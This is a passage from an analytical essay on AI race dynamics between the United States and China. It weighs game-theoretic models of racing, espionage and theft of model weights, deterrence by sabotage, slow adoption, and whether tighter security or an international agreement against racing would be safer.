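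The paper's recommendations cover chips, distillation and the export of American AI, but none deals directly with stolen weights. That is a serious omission for a plan that depends on a long lead. Anthropic expects that a government will be able to deploy some new AI capabilities within weeks. If so, a government that stole the model could do the same.

### Why a close race may be more dangerous

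*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), expresses Anthropic's worry about close races as a mathematical model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe.

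The teams differ in how much they mind losing. A team whose enmity *e* is 0 is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, but if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to that team.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's care is *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It prefers this to losing, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore be no more careful than

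*s* = Δ/*e*

without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. Between bitter enemies (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.4 allows a 40 per cent chance of safety. If spies reduce the lead to 0.1, the chance of safety falls to 10 per cent.

Knowing a rival's progress can also raise the danger, because teams that learn they are nearly level cut corners to win. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, and each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own ability or the other's, both choose a care level of one half, and the AI causes a disaster half the time. If both teams know both abilities, the average lead is one third, and the AI causes a disaster two-thirds of the time.

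On this model, espionage raises the danger by narrowing leads, revealing what rivals are doing, and making them angrier. Some writers who have studied the Soviet atomic spies conclude that people worried about AI safety should oppose AI espionage even if they don't care which side wins. They point out that spies who made up a tiny fraction of the Manhattan Project's staff probably sped up the Soviet bomb, and that the discovery of one spy in 1946 may have hurt the chances of international control of nuclear weapons.

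The same writers expect spying to matter less if AI progress comes mainly from using more computing power, since there would be fewer clever ideas to steal. That seems right for ideas but wrong for a model's weights, because a thief saves more by copying a model that took more computing power to train.

Researchers in this field often compare AI to nuclear technology, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. But the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use what its atomic spies sent, whereas a state that steals an AI model's weights needs only chips and people who can run the model. AI spies may therefore be able to achieve more than atomic spies did.

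The model also assumes that teams cannot negotiate, sabotage each other or go to war, and that the race ends with the first AI. In reality, a leader that can't see its rivals' progress may assume the worst and hurry, whereas with better information it would know it had time. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a more complex model in which a lopsided race is sometimes more dangerous than a close one, because a hostile team that is far behind can win only by taking extreme risks. In that case, espionage that narrowed the gap could make the race safer. But espionage may also make governments more hostile when they discover it, and greater enmity increases the danger in both models.

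### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the case for racing to superintelligence but argue that they imply states should not race. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability at almost everything. The premises are that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

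If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't realise what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win. The first contradicts the premises, the second is unlikely for a project of that size, and the third means a close race that the United States might lose.

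A country that avoided war would still have to control an AI system able to defeat a superpower's army. If it succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could probably ignore courts and elections, so a democracy that won the race might no longer be democratic. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only because they expected others to.

A government confident that it can steal the finished model has less reason to bomb the data centre, so very tight security could make war more likely. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified. Leaks would therefore reduce the risk of war only if they reassured worried leaders, and they may not.

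The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works best against people who expect AI to bring a sudden and total advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could roughly keep pace if AI improved military power gradually, and they distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead. Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line. It could therefore accept much of the paper and still want tighter chip controls, though a two-year lead in the technology Anthropic describes would probably alarm China much as a race to superintelligence would.

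Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as a game between two countries. They change the payoffs as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only one races: racer / other | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 2 each |
| Haste is more dangerous than racers admit | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 1 each |
| The winner may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 each | 3 / 0 | 1 each |
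| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 each | 3 / 0 | 1 each |

*Payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Higher is better, and they intend only the order of the numbers to matter.*

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Theft is one reason the racer's payoff falls from 4 to 3 in the third row. Another is that AI may improve in small steps, so that a country one step behind could defend itself and only a country many steps behind would be helpless.

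Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly true, but racing is still never worse than restraint. If the other country holds back, both choices are worth 3, and if it races, racing is worth 1 and restraint nothing. A government unsure of its rival would therefore still race. Restraint can be the better choice only with the payoffs in the last row. If *x* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is then worth 5*x* on average and racing 3*x* + (1 − *x*), so restraint is better when *x* is more than a third. The argument against racing therefore depends much more on the benefits of cooperation than on leaks.

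They may also have underestimated leaks. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0 in every row, but it should get more than that if it can steal the winner's model. If that payoff rises to 2 in the third row, restraint becomes the better reply to a racing rival, because the country could let its rival pay for the research and then copy the result. This would work only for a country able to run and improve what it stole, and it would not protect that country if the rival lost control of its AI.

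The case for racing also depends heavily on what China is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no true race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and companies were still publishing many of their models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race might push China into racing too. But American officials cannot be sure what China intends, and a wrong guess could do great harm.

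### Sabotaging rivals and keeping AI from rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to stop one another from gaining dominance through AI. A government that feared a rival's AI project could spy on it, secretly sabotage its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power and cooling systems, or ultimately fire missiles at its data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could expect its bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and says it already describes the AI superpowers' position.

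Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers should treat each other differently from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Deterrence may not work on rogue actors, so the great powers should keep chips and dangerous models away from them. They also argue that companies should protect their weights well enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but should not try to stop a superpower. Securing weights against a superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers, and in most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese citizens.

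Of these strategies, only this one treats weak states as a separate problem, and it sets an achievable standard of security. It also gives espionage a useful role, because a government that can see what a rival's project is doing does not have to bomb it on suspicion.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that threats to attack forbidden AI projects would remain a stable deterrent. As chips and training methods improve, a country will need a smaller data centre to build the same model, which makes a forbidden project easier to hide. If companies also learn to resist hackers and saboteurs, missiles may be the only threat left. Deterrence also fails if one government doesn't believe that its rival would attack. They think deterrence might buy time but are unsure whether it would reduce the danger overall.

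Copying also leaves a gap in the strategy. If China can steal or match an American model and a Chinese company publishes it, rogue actors will get it no matter how well American companies guard against terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by proposing an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that is as good at virology as an expert. The part of the plan that deals with weak states would then depend on China's agreement.

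### Adoption as the slow step

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the value of a lead in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how soon that transformation happens. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They most want to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

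If they are right, *V* is small for a lead of a few months, because the leading country would still be working out how to use its model when the follower got an equivalent one. Theft would matter less for the same reason. Governments might then do more good by spending money on training officials and repairing old software than on releasing the next model sooner. The history of electricity in the Russian army supports this view, and so does the low use of AI in poor countries that can download the same models as everyone else.

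The view is less convincing for uses that need little organisation. A hacking unit can switch to a better model in an afternoon, while the hospitals and water companies it attacks may take years to update their computers. Slow adoption makes the lead more dangerous here, because the attacker adopts faster than the defenders. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience is a sensible response, but hardening a country's computers is also slow.

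### Tighter security or an agreement

The belief that rivals will copy or steal whatever the leader builds can support opposite policies. One is to stop the leaks so that racing is worthwhile again. In the invented example, cutting the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent would raise *pV* from 20 to 36, above the 30 lost through haste. The other is to accept that the lead won't last and seek an agreement not to race.

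If protecting model weights from a superpower takes years, as Hendrycks and colleagues think, and AGI arrives before then, a country that starts racing now will take on the extra risks of racing while its lead is easiest to steal. To avoid this, it would have to improve security before speeding up development, which few companies in a race would choose to do.

A country gives up less by agreeing to hold back if leaks would have ended its lead anyway. But a country that broke the agreement could start from stolen weights and get ahead quickly, so the others would need early warning. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. That is doubtful while companies train their most powerful models as commercial products. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI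 systems could inspect a data centre and report only whether it was following the rules, which would protect its secrets, though they call the idea speculative. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes arguments that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposals for other arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

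Whether a country races or keeps an agreement, it needs to stop criminals and small hostile states from copying dangerous models. Keeping safety problems secret is harder to justify, because other developers may then repeat the same mistakes.

Weakly governed states' access to powerful AI depends less on whether the United States or China wins the race than on which model weights American and Chinese companies publish. A two-year American lead would not stop such a state from using a two-year-old model to design a pathogen. The United States and China could prevent this by agreeing on which weights companies may publish, but only if they did so before anyone released a model capable enough for that purpose.
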